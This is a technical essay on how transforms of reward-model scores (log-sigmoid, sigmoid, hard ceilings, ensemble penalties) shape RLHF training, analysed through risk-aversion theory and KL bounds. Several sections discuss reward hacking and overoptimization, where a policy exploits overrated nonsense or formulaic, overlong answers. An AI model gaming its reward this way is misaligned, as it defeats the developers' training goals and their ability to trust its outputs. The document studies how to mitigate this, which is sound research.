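With exp(10 · rank), the top tenth of the ranks accounts for 63% of the curve's total rise and the bottom half for less than 1%. With −exp(−10 · rank), the bottom tenth accounts for 63% and the top half for less than 1%, so nearly all the gain comes from getting out of the bottom ranks. The last two curves have the same shape as 1 − e^(−r) but apply to ranks instead of scores.

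The curves also worked on real models. Balashankar and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, and judged its responses with a reward model built on the larger PaLM-2 M. Compared with the best competing method, the convex curve raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. The concave curve raised worst-of-4 win rates by up to 5% for harmlessness.

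A concave curve is therefore the wrong choice for a developer who plans to keep only the best of several draws, at least if the reward model can be trusted. The derivation assumes this, since the reward model's own scores determine the winner. A steeply convex curve concentrates training on the highest scores, where overoptimization causes harm. The gains under a separate judge suggest that this harm didn't outweigh the benefit in these experiments, but that judge was trained on the same datasets.

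### What the minimum-variance theorem proves

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Fu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring the sigmoid. Policy training works from random samples, so each update is a noisy estimate of the ideal one. According to their theorem, the sigmoid gives the least noisy estimate within a certain class.

In the theorem's set-up, a person compares the policy's response with a reference response and reports 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. A win has probability σ(z), where z is the centred score. Training multiplies the reported 1 or 0 by the direction in which the model's weights would move to make the response more likely. By the theorem, of all the quantities that could replace the 1 or 0 and still average σ(z) for each response, σ(z) itself has the smallest variance.

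For a given response, every replacement has the same average, so they can differ only in how much they vary around it, and σ(z) doesn't vary. For example, when z = 0, the person's report is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.25, while σ(0) is always 0.5.

The result depends on the condition that the reward's average equal the probability of being preferred, which excludes the raw score and the log-sigmoid before the comparison begins. If the condition instead required an average of log σ(z), the same proof would show that the log-sigmoid is the least noisy choice. The theorem therefore gives a developer who has already decided to maximise the probability of being preferred a good reason to use the reward model's probability instead of a single simulated vote, but it doesn't justify the decision to maximise that probability.

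The class is also narrower than it needs to be. Subtracting the same number from every reward for a prompt breaks the condition, but it leaves the average update unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose two equally likely responses have σ(z) of 0.9 and 0.7, and their update directions for a single weight are +0.5 and −0.5. The two possible updates are +0.45 and −0.35, which average 0.05. After subtracting 0.8 from both rewards, both updates are +0.05, so the average is the same and there is no noise. Standard training algorithms already include a subtraction of this kind.

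A companion theorem bounds the variance of the total reward over a response by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount applied to later rewards. The bound holds for any curve that keeps the rewards between −1 and 1, so it gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid to other bounded curves. Fu and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, which makes the bound infinite. Their measurements indicate that bounded rewards may still steady the training, but neither theorem shows that the sigmoid is the right target.

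### Consistency is not strength

Every curve so far starts from the probability that people prefer one response to another. A gap in Bradley-Terry scores measures that probability. As *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it, larger gaps "make the preference more reliable". Developers tend to read a large gap as a large improvement, but people can reliably prefer a response that is only slightly better.

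*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model assigns both the same score gap. The gap can reflect how much the choice matters only if people choose less consistently when less is at stake, which they don't do when the difference is an obvious spelling mistake.

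A transform can't fix this, because both pairs have the same scores. Suppose the gap in each pair is 4, meaning that 98% of people prefer the better response, and the base policy gives both responses equal probability. With the flawed response as the reference and β = 1, the log-sigmoid raises the better response's probability to 66%. The policy then gives dangerous medical advice about a third of the time, and makes the spelling mistake equally often. With the better response as the reference, its probability rises to 96.5% in both pairs. A developer could set a high reference for medical prompts and a low one for spelling, but would need another source of information about which prompts matter.

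Wang and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that Bradley-Terry scores don't automatically correspond to utilities. In their example of three responses, the first improvement matters a great deal and the second very little, though both add the same amount to the score. Using the log-sigmoid means assuming that improvements beyond the reference are minor, which is right in this case but would be wrong if the second improvement removed a dangerous error.

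Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from choices alone. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a prompt about style. Two developers agree on which response is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their recorded comparisons are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less. Trade-offs between prompts occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the loss on 27 of them ended up higher than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

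One remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, taking roughly 6–10% longer per pair than when just choosing the better response. On the resulting scale, replacing a broken reply about data structures with a full answer was worth 6.34, while replacing one accurate explanation of the nuclear family with another, more formal one was worth 0.13.

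As a test of whether the extra information helps, labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO trained on the amounts labellers said they would pay favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the payment version matched the labellers' choice 92% of the time. The labellers never spent any money, so the amounts may be inflated, but they clearly contain information that the choices don't.

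### Doubling the scores

The unit of score is a further difficulty. In Bradley-Terry training, a response's odds of being preferred rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, with each extra point. Doubling every score would change a predicted preference of 88% to 98% and fit the data worse, so in this sense the data determine the unit, though they never determine the prompt constant C(x).

The unit still depends on who chose and how. Suppose three people judge each pair independently and the developer records the majority choice. A response that one judge would prefer 73% of the time then wins 82% of the time, and a score gap of 1 becomes about 1.5. A preference of 88% becomes 96%, and a gap of 2 becomes 3.2. The responses and people's tastes have not changed, but the labels are less noisy, so the score gaps grow by half or more.

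Some reward models have no such unit. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so its scores may be any increasing function of the true reward. They propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative way to train one. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-k, but if a developer applies a log-sigmoid to such scores, σ(z) is not guaranteed to be a preference probability.

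When training uses raw scores, doubling them all has the same effect as halving β, so doubling β as well restores the original policy exactly. This correction fails with the log-sigmoid because doubling the scores also changes the slope at each response. The slope falls to 0.1 at 2.2 points above the reference, and doubling moves a response there from 1.1 points above. The table shows the effect of multiplying β and the scores of A, B and C by the same factor, with B as the reference.

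| Scores and β multiplied by | A (curt) | B (good) | C (long, polished) |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.5 | 19.1% | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 57.5% | 25.3% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 63.0% | 22.1% |
| very large | 11.9% | 70.5% | 17.6% |

With raw scores, every row would be 5.6%, 33.2% and 61.2%. With the log-sigmoid, the effective shape of the curve depends on the unit. When the scores are very small, they all lie close to the bend, where the curve is nearly straight with a slope of one half, so the first row is what raw scores give at β = 2. When the scores are very large, the bend becomes a sharp corner. Training then rewards improvement only up to the reference, so B and C keep the 4-to-1 ratio they had in the base policy.

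The sigmoid's effect also depends on the unit of score. Fu and colleagues included σ(2z) and σ(3z) among the curves they compared, which is the same as doubling or tripling the scores. As the factor grows, the sigmoid approaches a step from 0 to 1 at the reference score. The average of these steps over many references from the base policy gives the response's rank among them, so with a large enough factor PAR becomes training on ranks.

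Stretching the scores doesn't change their ranks, but ranks have their own unit, the percentile. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts as much as moving from the 80th to the 90th, whatever the size of the real improvement. If the base policy gives many nearly identical answers to a prompt, trivial differences among them can take up most of the scale.

A developer can check the Bradley-Terry unit by comparing predicted preferences with actual choices on pairs held out of training, and rescale the scores if the two disagree. This makes σ(z) a more reliable estimate of how often people prefer a response. But σ(z) still doesn't measure how much the preference matters, so correcting a spelling mistake and correcting an error in medical advice can get the same probability.

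Scores based on payments would have a meaningful unit and would remove the usual reason for applying a concave transformation. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a developer's preferences between models satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, there is a score whose average ranks the models in the developer's order of preference. Multiplying that score by a positive constant or shifting it separately for each prompt preserves the rankings, but any other change alters some of them. If a reward model learned this score perfectly, training on the score's log-sigmoid would favour the model the developer likes less in some comparisons.

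## The attitude to risk that a transform implies

Training maximises the average of the transformed scores, so the transform's shape also determines how training treats variation in scores. Suppose one policy always scores 2 points above the reference value, while another is equally likely to score 5 points above it or 1 point below. Both average 2 points above, so training on raw scores rates them equally. A concave transform favours the steady policy, and economists' measures of risk aversion can be used to quantify how strongly.

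### Expected utility and the Arrow-Pratt coefficient

In expected-utility theory, a person assigns each possible outcome a numerical utility u and prefers the gamble with the highest average utility. Apart from the KL penalty, the training objective has the same form. The outcome is the centred score z, the transform is the utility function, and the policy's distribution over responses is the gamble.

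Jensen's inequality explains why a concave curve favours steady results. Such a curve never rises above any of its tangents. For a gamble with average score m, the tangent at m gives

u(z) ≤ u(m) + u′(m) · (z − m).

Averaging both sides over the gamble removes the last term, because z − m averages zero. The gamble's average utility is therefore at most u(m), the utility of getting its average score for certain. A convex curve reverses the inequality, and a straight line makes the two sides equal. This is why economists call concave curves risk-averse, convex curves risk-seeking and straight lines risk-neutral. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to reward-model scores.

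A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed score that has the same utility as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average score minus its certainty equivalent, which is the number of points a risk-averse person would give up to avoid the gamble.

The usual measure of risk aversion at a given score comes from Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964, reprinted 1992):

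A(z) = −u″(z)/u′(z).

The Arrow-Pratt coefficient of risk aversion, A = −u″/u′, is named after Pratt and the economist Kenneth Arrow. The second derivative u″ shows how fast the slope is changing, and dividing by the slope u′ makes the measure independent of the scale of u. For example, multiplying u by 5 leaves A unchanged, although it has the same effect on training as dividing β by 5.

Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, motivates the formula with a choice between accepting a small gamble ε, which averages zero, and giving up a sure amount a. A person is indifferent when the average of u(z + ε) equals u(z − a). If the gamble has variance v, the left side is roughly u(z) + ½u″(z)v and the right side roughly u(z) − a·u′(z). Setting them equal gives

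a ≈ ½ · A(z) · v.

This approximation holds only for small gambles. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) calls A a measure of local risk aversion and defines a separate property for people who pay proportionally more to insure against larger risks. A theorem in Crawford's *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* (1991) covers large gambles too. If one curve's coefficient is at least as high as another's at every score, the first curve never gives a gamble a higher certainty equivalent than the second does. The coefficients meet this condition exactly when the first curve is a concave function of the second.

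### Coefficients of the main curves

The coefficients below come from differentiating each formula directly, not from the papers that proposed the curves.

The log-sigmoid has slope 1 − σ(z) and second derivative −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so

A(z) = σ(z).

The absolute risk aversion of the log-sigmoid transform equals the probability that the response beats the reference. It is close to 0 for very poor responses and approaches 1 for very good ones.

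The plain sigmoid has slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Differentiating again multiplies this by 1 − 2σ(z), so

A(z) = 2σ(z) − 1 = tanh(z/2).

The sigmoid's risk aversion is negative below the reference value, so it is risk-seeking there. The log-sigmoid is the logarithm of the sigmoid, and the logarithm is concave, so by Pratt's theorem the log-sigmoid gives every uncertain gamble a lower certainty equivalent than the sigmoid does.

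A hard ceiling, u = min(z, 0), is a straight line up to the reference value and flat above it. It implies risk neutrality for gambles whose outcomes all fall below the reference, and indifference among all scores above it. Risk aversion comes only from the kink at the reference, so it applies only to gambles with outcomes on both sides.

| Centred score z | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
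| A for log-sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| A for sigmoid | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| A for hard ceiling | 0 | 0 | kink | flat | flat |
| A for 1 − e^(−z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues start from a standard economics curve with constant relative risk aversion, for which A is a constant divided by the outcome. This curve becomes infinitely steep as the outcome approaches zero. They replace its lowest part with a straight line, and the best settings in their search give u = 2z below a threshold of 0 and u = log(1 + z) above it. A is 0 below the threshold and 1/(1 + z) above it, falling from 1 just above the threshold to 0.2 at a score of 4. Both this curve and the log-sigmoid flatten as scores rise, but risk aversion increases with the score under the log-sigmoid, whereas here it decreases above the threshold.

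### Pricing a gamble

The next table gives certainty equivalents for the gamble from the start of the section, and for the same gamble with every outcome lowered by 4 points.

| Training on | Even chance of 5 or −1 | Even chance of 1 or −5 |
|---|---|---|
| raw score | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| sigmoid | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| log-sigmoid | 0.07 | −2.59 |
| 2z below 0, log(1 + z) above | −0.05 | −2.33 |
| 1 − e^(−z) | −0.31 | −4.31 |
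| hard ceiling at 0 | −0.50 | −2.50 |

Under the log-sigmoid, the first gamble's value is the average of log σ(5) = −0.007 and log σ(−1) = −1.313, which is −0.660. A sure score of 0.07 has the same utility. A sure score of 2 has a utility of −0.127, so it is much better than the gamble under the log-sigmoid.

The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid differ in how they treat the probability of winning. The gamble's two outcomes beat the reference 99.3% and 26.9% of the time, which averages 63.1%. The sigmoid values the gamble at exactly this average because it measures the probability of winning. The log-sigmoid averages the logarithms of the two probabilities, which amounts to taking their geometric mean, 51.7%, so it is risk-averse about the probability of winning itself. Both averages are well below the 88.1% probability of winning with a sure score of 2.

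The small-gamble formula gives a premium of about 4 points here, roughly twice the true premium of 1.93. It uses the gamble's variance of 9 and the log-sigmoid's coefficient at the average score of 2, which is 0.88. The coefficient falls to 0.27 at a score of −1, so its value at the average overstates the aversion to the whole gamble.

Under the sigmoid, the gamble in the second column is worth more than a guaranteed score of −2, its average. On a prompt where the policy does badly, training on the sigmoid therefore favours responses that occasionally succeed over consistently mediocre ones. That may suit a coding problem, but it is questionable for harmlessness, where a score of −5 could mean dangerous advice.

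Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid from the wish to imitate good responses, and didn't state any of these attitudes as a goal. In economics too, a curve can combine different motives. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) shows that a person's risk aversion depends partly on how quickly extra money loses its value to them and partly on a separate attitude to "pure risk". Likewise, the curve alone doesn't show whether a developer flattens high scores because further improvements matter little or because they want to avoid uneven quality.

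### Variation among sampled responses

A policy's scores vary when it gives different responses to the same prompt. An unconstrained policy can avoid this variation by choosing its response, unlike a person who must accept or refuse a gamble. If responses scoring 5, 2 and −1 are all available, its best choice under any increasing transform is the one that scores 5. Aversion to this kind of variation matters only when the policy can't always give the highest-scoring response.

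Suppose half the base policy's answers to a prompt are brief and score 2, and the other half are detailed and equally likely to score 5 or −1. If training can adjust the probability of every answer separately, it can keep the good detailed answers and drop the bad ones. If instead each detailed answer depends on a fact that the model gets right only half the time, and nothing in the model distinguishes right from wrong, training can change only how often the policy gives a detailed answer. The table shows the share of detailed answers at the optimum in both cases.

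| Training on | β | Training can select the good detailed answers | Training can change only the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw score | 1 | 91% | 50% |
| raw score | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| log-sigmoid | 1 | 42% | 37% |
| log-sigmoid | 0.1 | 62% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the same curve and the same β nearly eliminate detailed answers in one case and increase them in the other. When training can change only the style, it compares the average utilities, −0.660 and −0.127, and a smaller β magnifies the difference. When training can select individual answers, a style gains probability in proportion to the average of exp(u/β) over its answers. For the log-sigmoid, exp(u/β) is σ(z)^(1/β), whose Arrow-Pratt coefficient is

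σ(z) − (1 − σ(z))/β.

This coefficient is negative for every score below −log β, which is 2.3 when β = 0.1. Below that score, training favours styles with widely varying results, because it can keep the successes. With raw scores, the coefficient is −1/β at every score. Real language models lie between the two cases, since they can predict some of their own failures but not all.

Some methods target this variation directly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of the responses sampled for a prompt. With α = 0.5, the even chance of 5 or −1 is worth −1, and the sure 2 is still worth 2. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. They calculate it with the formula

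CVaR = the highest value, over all η, of η − (1/α) · average of max(η − z, 0),

where z is now the reward minus the KL charge. For a fixed η, this is the average of a curve that rises with slope 1/α up to η and is flat above it. CVaR training therefore uses a hard ceiling, but one that moves as the policy's responses change, whereas the log-sigmoid's reference value stays where the developer put it.

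Earlier CVaR methods fix α before training. Liu and colleagues supply α to the model as an input, so a developer can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. A second network predicts the right η for each prompt and α. In experiments with models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, one model trained this way performed about as well as separate models each trained for a single value of α. Feeding α into the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than stating α in the prompt.

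### Variation among prompts

A model may also do well on some prompts and badly on others. Under the log-sigmoid, a centred score of 2 on each of two prompts is better than 5 on one and −1 on the other. This preference doesn't affect the exact optimum, which is found separately for each prompt. In real training, all prompts share the same network weights and a limited number of updates, so progress on one can come at the expense of another.

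The log-sigmoid is steepest at low scores, so it concentrates training on prompts where the policy scores badly. Some algorithms largely cancel this effect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their rewards by their standard deviation. If all the scores for a prompt lie on a nearly straight stretch of the curve, this division cancels out the slope.

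Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on log-sigmoid-transformed scores gave fewer responses with very high scores, and fewer with very low ones, than a model trained on untransformed scores. They compared the models at about the same KL divergence from the base policy and measured each response's score relative to the base policy's median for that prompt. Their comparison pools all the prompts, so it doesn't separate variation among responses to one prompt from variation among prompts.

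The two can be separated when the reward is only 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as is common in training on mathematics and code. Any transform of such a reward satisfies

u(r) = u(0) + (u(1) − u(0)) · r.

When a reward has only two possible scores, a transform only shifts and rescales it, because there is no middle score whose value could change relative to the other two. Choosing another β would have the same effect. The transform's curvature does have an effect if the transform applies to the prompt's success rate p, the probability of a correct answer.

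Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common algorithms already maximise a function h(p), averaged over prompts. Its slope determines how much a small improvement on each prompt counts. Training only on correct answers corresponds roughly to h(p) = log p, and an idealised version of GRPO corresponds to 2·arcsin(√p). Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, analyse other choices, including the probability of at least one success in k attempts. They also propose a smoothed maximum of the sampled rewards,

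t · log(average of e^(r/t)),

which approaches the highest reward as t shrinks and the average as t grows.

| Function of the success rate p | Slope at p = 1% | at 50% | at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (basic policy-gradient training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| log p (training on correct answers) | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 2·arcsin(√p) (GRPO) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| at least one success in 8 attempts | 7.5 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
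| smoothed maximum, t = 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

A concave function of the success rate gives the hardest prompts the most weight. GRPO's function is concave only up to a success rate of 50%. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CurveRL* that the function also emphasises prompts the model nearly always gets right.

The smoothed maximum is risk-seeking about variation among answers to one prompt and risk-averse about variation among prompts. With t = 0.3, a prompt with a 50% success rate gets a value of 0.80, because one success in a batch counts for nearly as much as several. Two such prompts therefore average 0.80, while one that always succeeds and one that always fails average 0.50. Calling a training objective "risk-averse" is therefore incomplete without specifying which variation it penalises.

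Researchers disagree about how much these functions matter. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to p itself. With only one question, all of them have the same optimum, and so they do with many questions if the model is flexible enough to answer every one correctly. Decugis and colleagues agree about the single prompt but argue that a concave function changes how training divides its effort among several. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, with the smoothed maximum, it solved 46% of a set of programming problems with a budget of 500,000 tokens per problem, against 44% for GRPO. With 1,000 tokens the figures were 19% and 18%, and at the budgets in between GRPO was level or slightly ahead. (The larger gains in *DecompRL* at high budgets came from splitting programs into parts and recombining them.)

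Sun and colleagues report a more consistent benefit from a method that outperformed GRPO on several reasoning benchmarks. It weights each prompt based on how its success rate ranks among all prompts and how many prompts have similar rates. They still define the best weights relative to a utility function that the developer chooses, so a different attitude to uneven performance would lead to different weights.

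### Uncertainty about a response's quality

Overoptimization involves another kind of risk, that the reward model is wrong about a particular response. Suppose it gives two responses a centred score of 2. One resembles thousands of its training examples. The other is unusual, and its true quality is equally likely to be 5 or −1. The log-sigmoid turns both scores into −0.127. If it were applied to 5 and −1 separately, the results would average −0.660, but the reward model outputs only the mean of the two, 2. Any other function of a single score has the same limitation, because it must give equal scores the same value.

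A Bradley-Terry score doesn't show how reliable it is. A predicted preference of 50% may mean that people are evenly divided, or that the reward model has seen nothing similar. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) estimates the division among people from differences between annotators, and the reward model's unfamiliarity from disagreement among several models. It lowers the reward when either is large. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in decision-making and simulated control tasks, not in language models.

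For language models, researchers usually train an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores:

- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ

Averaging the reward models' scores provides little protection, because a single model that greatly overrates a response still raises the average. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization in best-of-k, while subtracting a penalty for variance or taking the lowest score prevented it.

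An ordinary concave curve can also respond to uncertainty if the developer uses an ensemble and transforms each member's score before averaging. If two members score a response at 5 and −1, averaging their log-sigmoids gives −0.660. Averaging the scores before applying the log-sigmoid gives −0.127, and the disagreement has no effect.

None of this works unless the scores share a zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observe that if each reward model has its own prompt constant C(x), the lowest score or the median across the ensemble is meaningless. A member that scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do would always supply the minimum. They avoid this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. Subtracting each member's own score for a reference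 response would also remove the constants.

### A price for uncertainty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula that includes all three of these rules. They replace the single score with a probability distribution p over the response's possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may then substitute a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary chooses Q to minimise

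average reward under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

The solution multiplies the probability of each possible reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescales. This is the formula for the optimal policy with the sign reversed, so it moves probability towards low rewards. For an even chance of 5 or −1 and β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of −1 from 50% to 99.8%. Substituting the solution back gives the effective reward to use in training:

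−β · log(average of e^(−r/β) under p).

In economic terms, this is the certainty equivalent for the curve −e^(−r/β), whose Arrow-Pratt coefficient is 1/β at every score. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², it simplifies to

μ − s²/(2β).

The deduction is half the coefficient times the variance. Pratt's approximation for small gambles has the same form, but here the formula is exact for a normal distribution of any variance.

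As β grows, the effective reward approaches the ensemble's average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. The variance penalty matches the one in Coste and colleagues' remaining rule, with λ = 1/(2β). The table applies both formulas to a response that two ensemble members score at 5 and −1.

| β | Full formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 1 | −0.31 | −2.5 |
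| 0.1 | −0.93 | −43 |

The simplified version works well for large β, but for small β it falls far below −1, the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the simplified version as the default, because practical ensembles are too small to show the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate typically has a relative error of about 71%.

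Hahami and colleagues' claim that the theory sets λ, so that developers need not tune it, is less convincing. They acknowledge that they set the policy's KL penalty equal to the adversary's penalty only for simplicity, and the two have different purposes. Coste and colleagues got their best best-of-k results with λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1. At their reinforcement-learning coefficient of 0.01, the formula would set λ to 50. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments on whether such a large deduction would help.

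The mathematics doesn't require pessimism either. Hahami and colleagues show that under the Bayesian interpretation of the optimal policy, averaging over uncertain rewards gives

+β · log(average of e^(r/β) under p),

which rewards uncertainty. With β = 1, the response that scores 5 or −1 would get an effective reward of 4.31, more than twice its average. They choose the pessimistic version because they want to prevent reward hacking.

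Either version depends on the ensemble's members disagreeing about the responses they score wrongly. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two reward models from different pretrained networks chose different winners among 16 new responses more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained networks gave better results than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. Taking the lowest score worked less well than the other rules, which Hahami and colleagues attribute to small ensembles whose members make similar errors.

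All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained for summary quality wrote overly long summaries. The reward models all scored such responses highly, so a deduction for disagreement would have been small.

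## What flattening the scores can and cannot prevent in theory

A saturating curve limits how much any response can gain from a high score, whether or not the score is right. It can therefore help even when every reward model in an ensemble makes the same error. For the log-sigmoid, a short calculation gives this limit.

### A limit on how far training moves the policy

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the log-sigmoid multiplies each response's base probability by a weight, w = σ(z)^(1/β), and then rescales. If W is the average weight under the base policy,

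π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) = w(y) / W.

The KL divergence is the trained policy's average of the logarithm of this ratio, so

KL(π* ‖ π0) = (average of log w under π*) − log W.

Since σ(z) never exceeds 1, neither does w, and log w is never positive. The KL divergence is therefore at most −log W.

The choice of reference value puts a floor under W. With the reference at the 85th percentile, 15% of the base policy's responses have z of at least 0, and each of these has a weight of at least (1/2)^(1/β). Even if all the others had a weight of zero, W would be at least 0.15 · (1/2)^(1/β), which gives

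KL(π* ‖ π0) ≤ log(1/0.15) + (log 2)/β ≈ 1.9 + 0.69/β.

This limit is 2.6 nats at β = 1 and 8.8 nats at β = 0.1. Raw scores have no comparable limit. If a prompt's raw scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy is 1/(2β²) nats from the base policy, which is 0.5 nats at β = 1 and 50 nats at β = 0.1.

The bound is often loose. For the responses A, B and C, with B as the reference and β = 1, W is 0.348 and the bound is 1.06 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.26 nats. The bound is also too weak to be useful at the coefficients developers choose. At the smallest β that Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness with transformed scores, it allows 36 nats, while they compared their jointly trained helpful and harmless policies at about 14 nats. The sigmoid has a similar bound of roughly 1/(2β), because its values stop at 1 and a random base-policy response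 beats another half the time. Fu and colleagues trained with β = 0.005, which gives a bound of 100 nats.

The same calculation also shows that no single response's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/W, which is at most 13 at β = 1 and about 6,800 at β = 0.1. This limit matters most for responses that are very rare under the base policy and that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose the base policy also produces a fourth response, D, once in a million draws, and the reward model gives it a score of 30 even though it is nonsense. With raw scores and β = 1, D's weight is e^30, or about 10 trillion, and the trained policy produces almost nothing else. With the log-sigmoid, D's probability rises only to about three in a million. A score of 300 would make no difference, since D's weight is already almost exactly 1.

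### What happens as the penalty shrinks

The protection against D weakens as β falls. The table uses the log-sigmoid with B as the reference. (A's share is 17.1% in the first row and negligible in the others.)

| β | B (good) | C (long, polished) | D (nonsense) | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 25.3% | 0.0003% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0.004% | 3.6 |
| 0.02 | almost 0 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 8.6 |
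| 0.01 | almost 0 | 23.5% | 76.5% | 13.5 |
| 0.005 | almost 0 | almost 0 | over 99.9% | 13.8 |

As β goes to zero, the optimal policy under any strictly increasing transform always gives the top-scoring response. Let δ be the gap in transformed score between the top-scoring response and some other response. Training multiplies the odds of the other response against the top one by e^(−δ/β), which goes to zero with β however small δ is. The transform affects only how small β has to be before the top-scoring response dominates. D overtakes C at a β of about 2.3 with raw scores and about 0.011 with the log-sigmoid, but some developers train with coefficients near or below the lower figure.

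This argument doesn't apply to a hard ceiling at the reference value, because a hard ceiling isn't strictly increasing. B, C and D all reach the ceiling, so their scores tie, and D's probability stays at about two in a million however small β becomes. With the ceiling at the 85th percentile, the KL divergence is at most log(1/0.15), or 1.9 nats, for any β.

Best-of-k depends only on the ranking of the responses, so with a single reward model, applying a log-sigmoid to its scores does not change the output. Wang and colleagues tested best-of-k only with combined reward models.

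Best-of-k, however, can return D only if D is among the k draws, so it raises D's probability by a factor of at most k. With 16 draws, it returns D at most 16 times in a million, and a developer would need nearly 700,000 draws to get D half the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the usual formula for converting k into a KL divergence gives an upper limit.

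A transform also cannot correct a wrong ranking. If the reward model scores the worse of two responses higher, any increasing transform keeps them in that order, and training shifts the odds towards the worse one. The log-sigmoid reduces this shift substantially only where its curve is flat. With β = 1 and a 2-point gap between the scores, training on raw scores multiplies the odds in favour of the worse response by 7.4. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.1 if the scores are 2 and 4 points above the reference value, but 6.6 if they are 2 and 4 points below it.

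### Catastrophic Goodhart

For one kind of reward error, an upper limit on the score makes a difference in principle as well as in degree. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true quality and an error in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their analysis, whether a KL penalty keeps the error under control depends on how often the base policy's responses have extreme errors.

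A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), with a above zero. Suppose rewards have such a tail, and consider a policy that behaves like the base policy except that it produces rewards above some large t with probability c/t. These rewards raise the average by at least about c. If F(t) is the base policy's chance of exceeding t, the KL divergence is roughly

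(c/t) · log((c/t)/F(t)).

For an exponential tail, log(1/F(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence approaches a fixed multiple of c. A higher average reward therefore requires more divergence. For a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. The table shows this for a tail with F(t) = 1/t³.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
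|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 150,000 | 0.005 |

The policy's average score rises even as its KL divergence from the reference model shrinks. With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), scoring above 1,000 in 1% of responses would raise the average by 10 and require a divergence of 9.9 nats.

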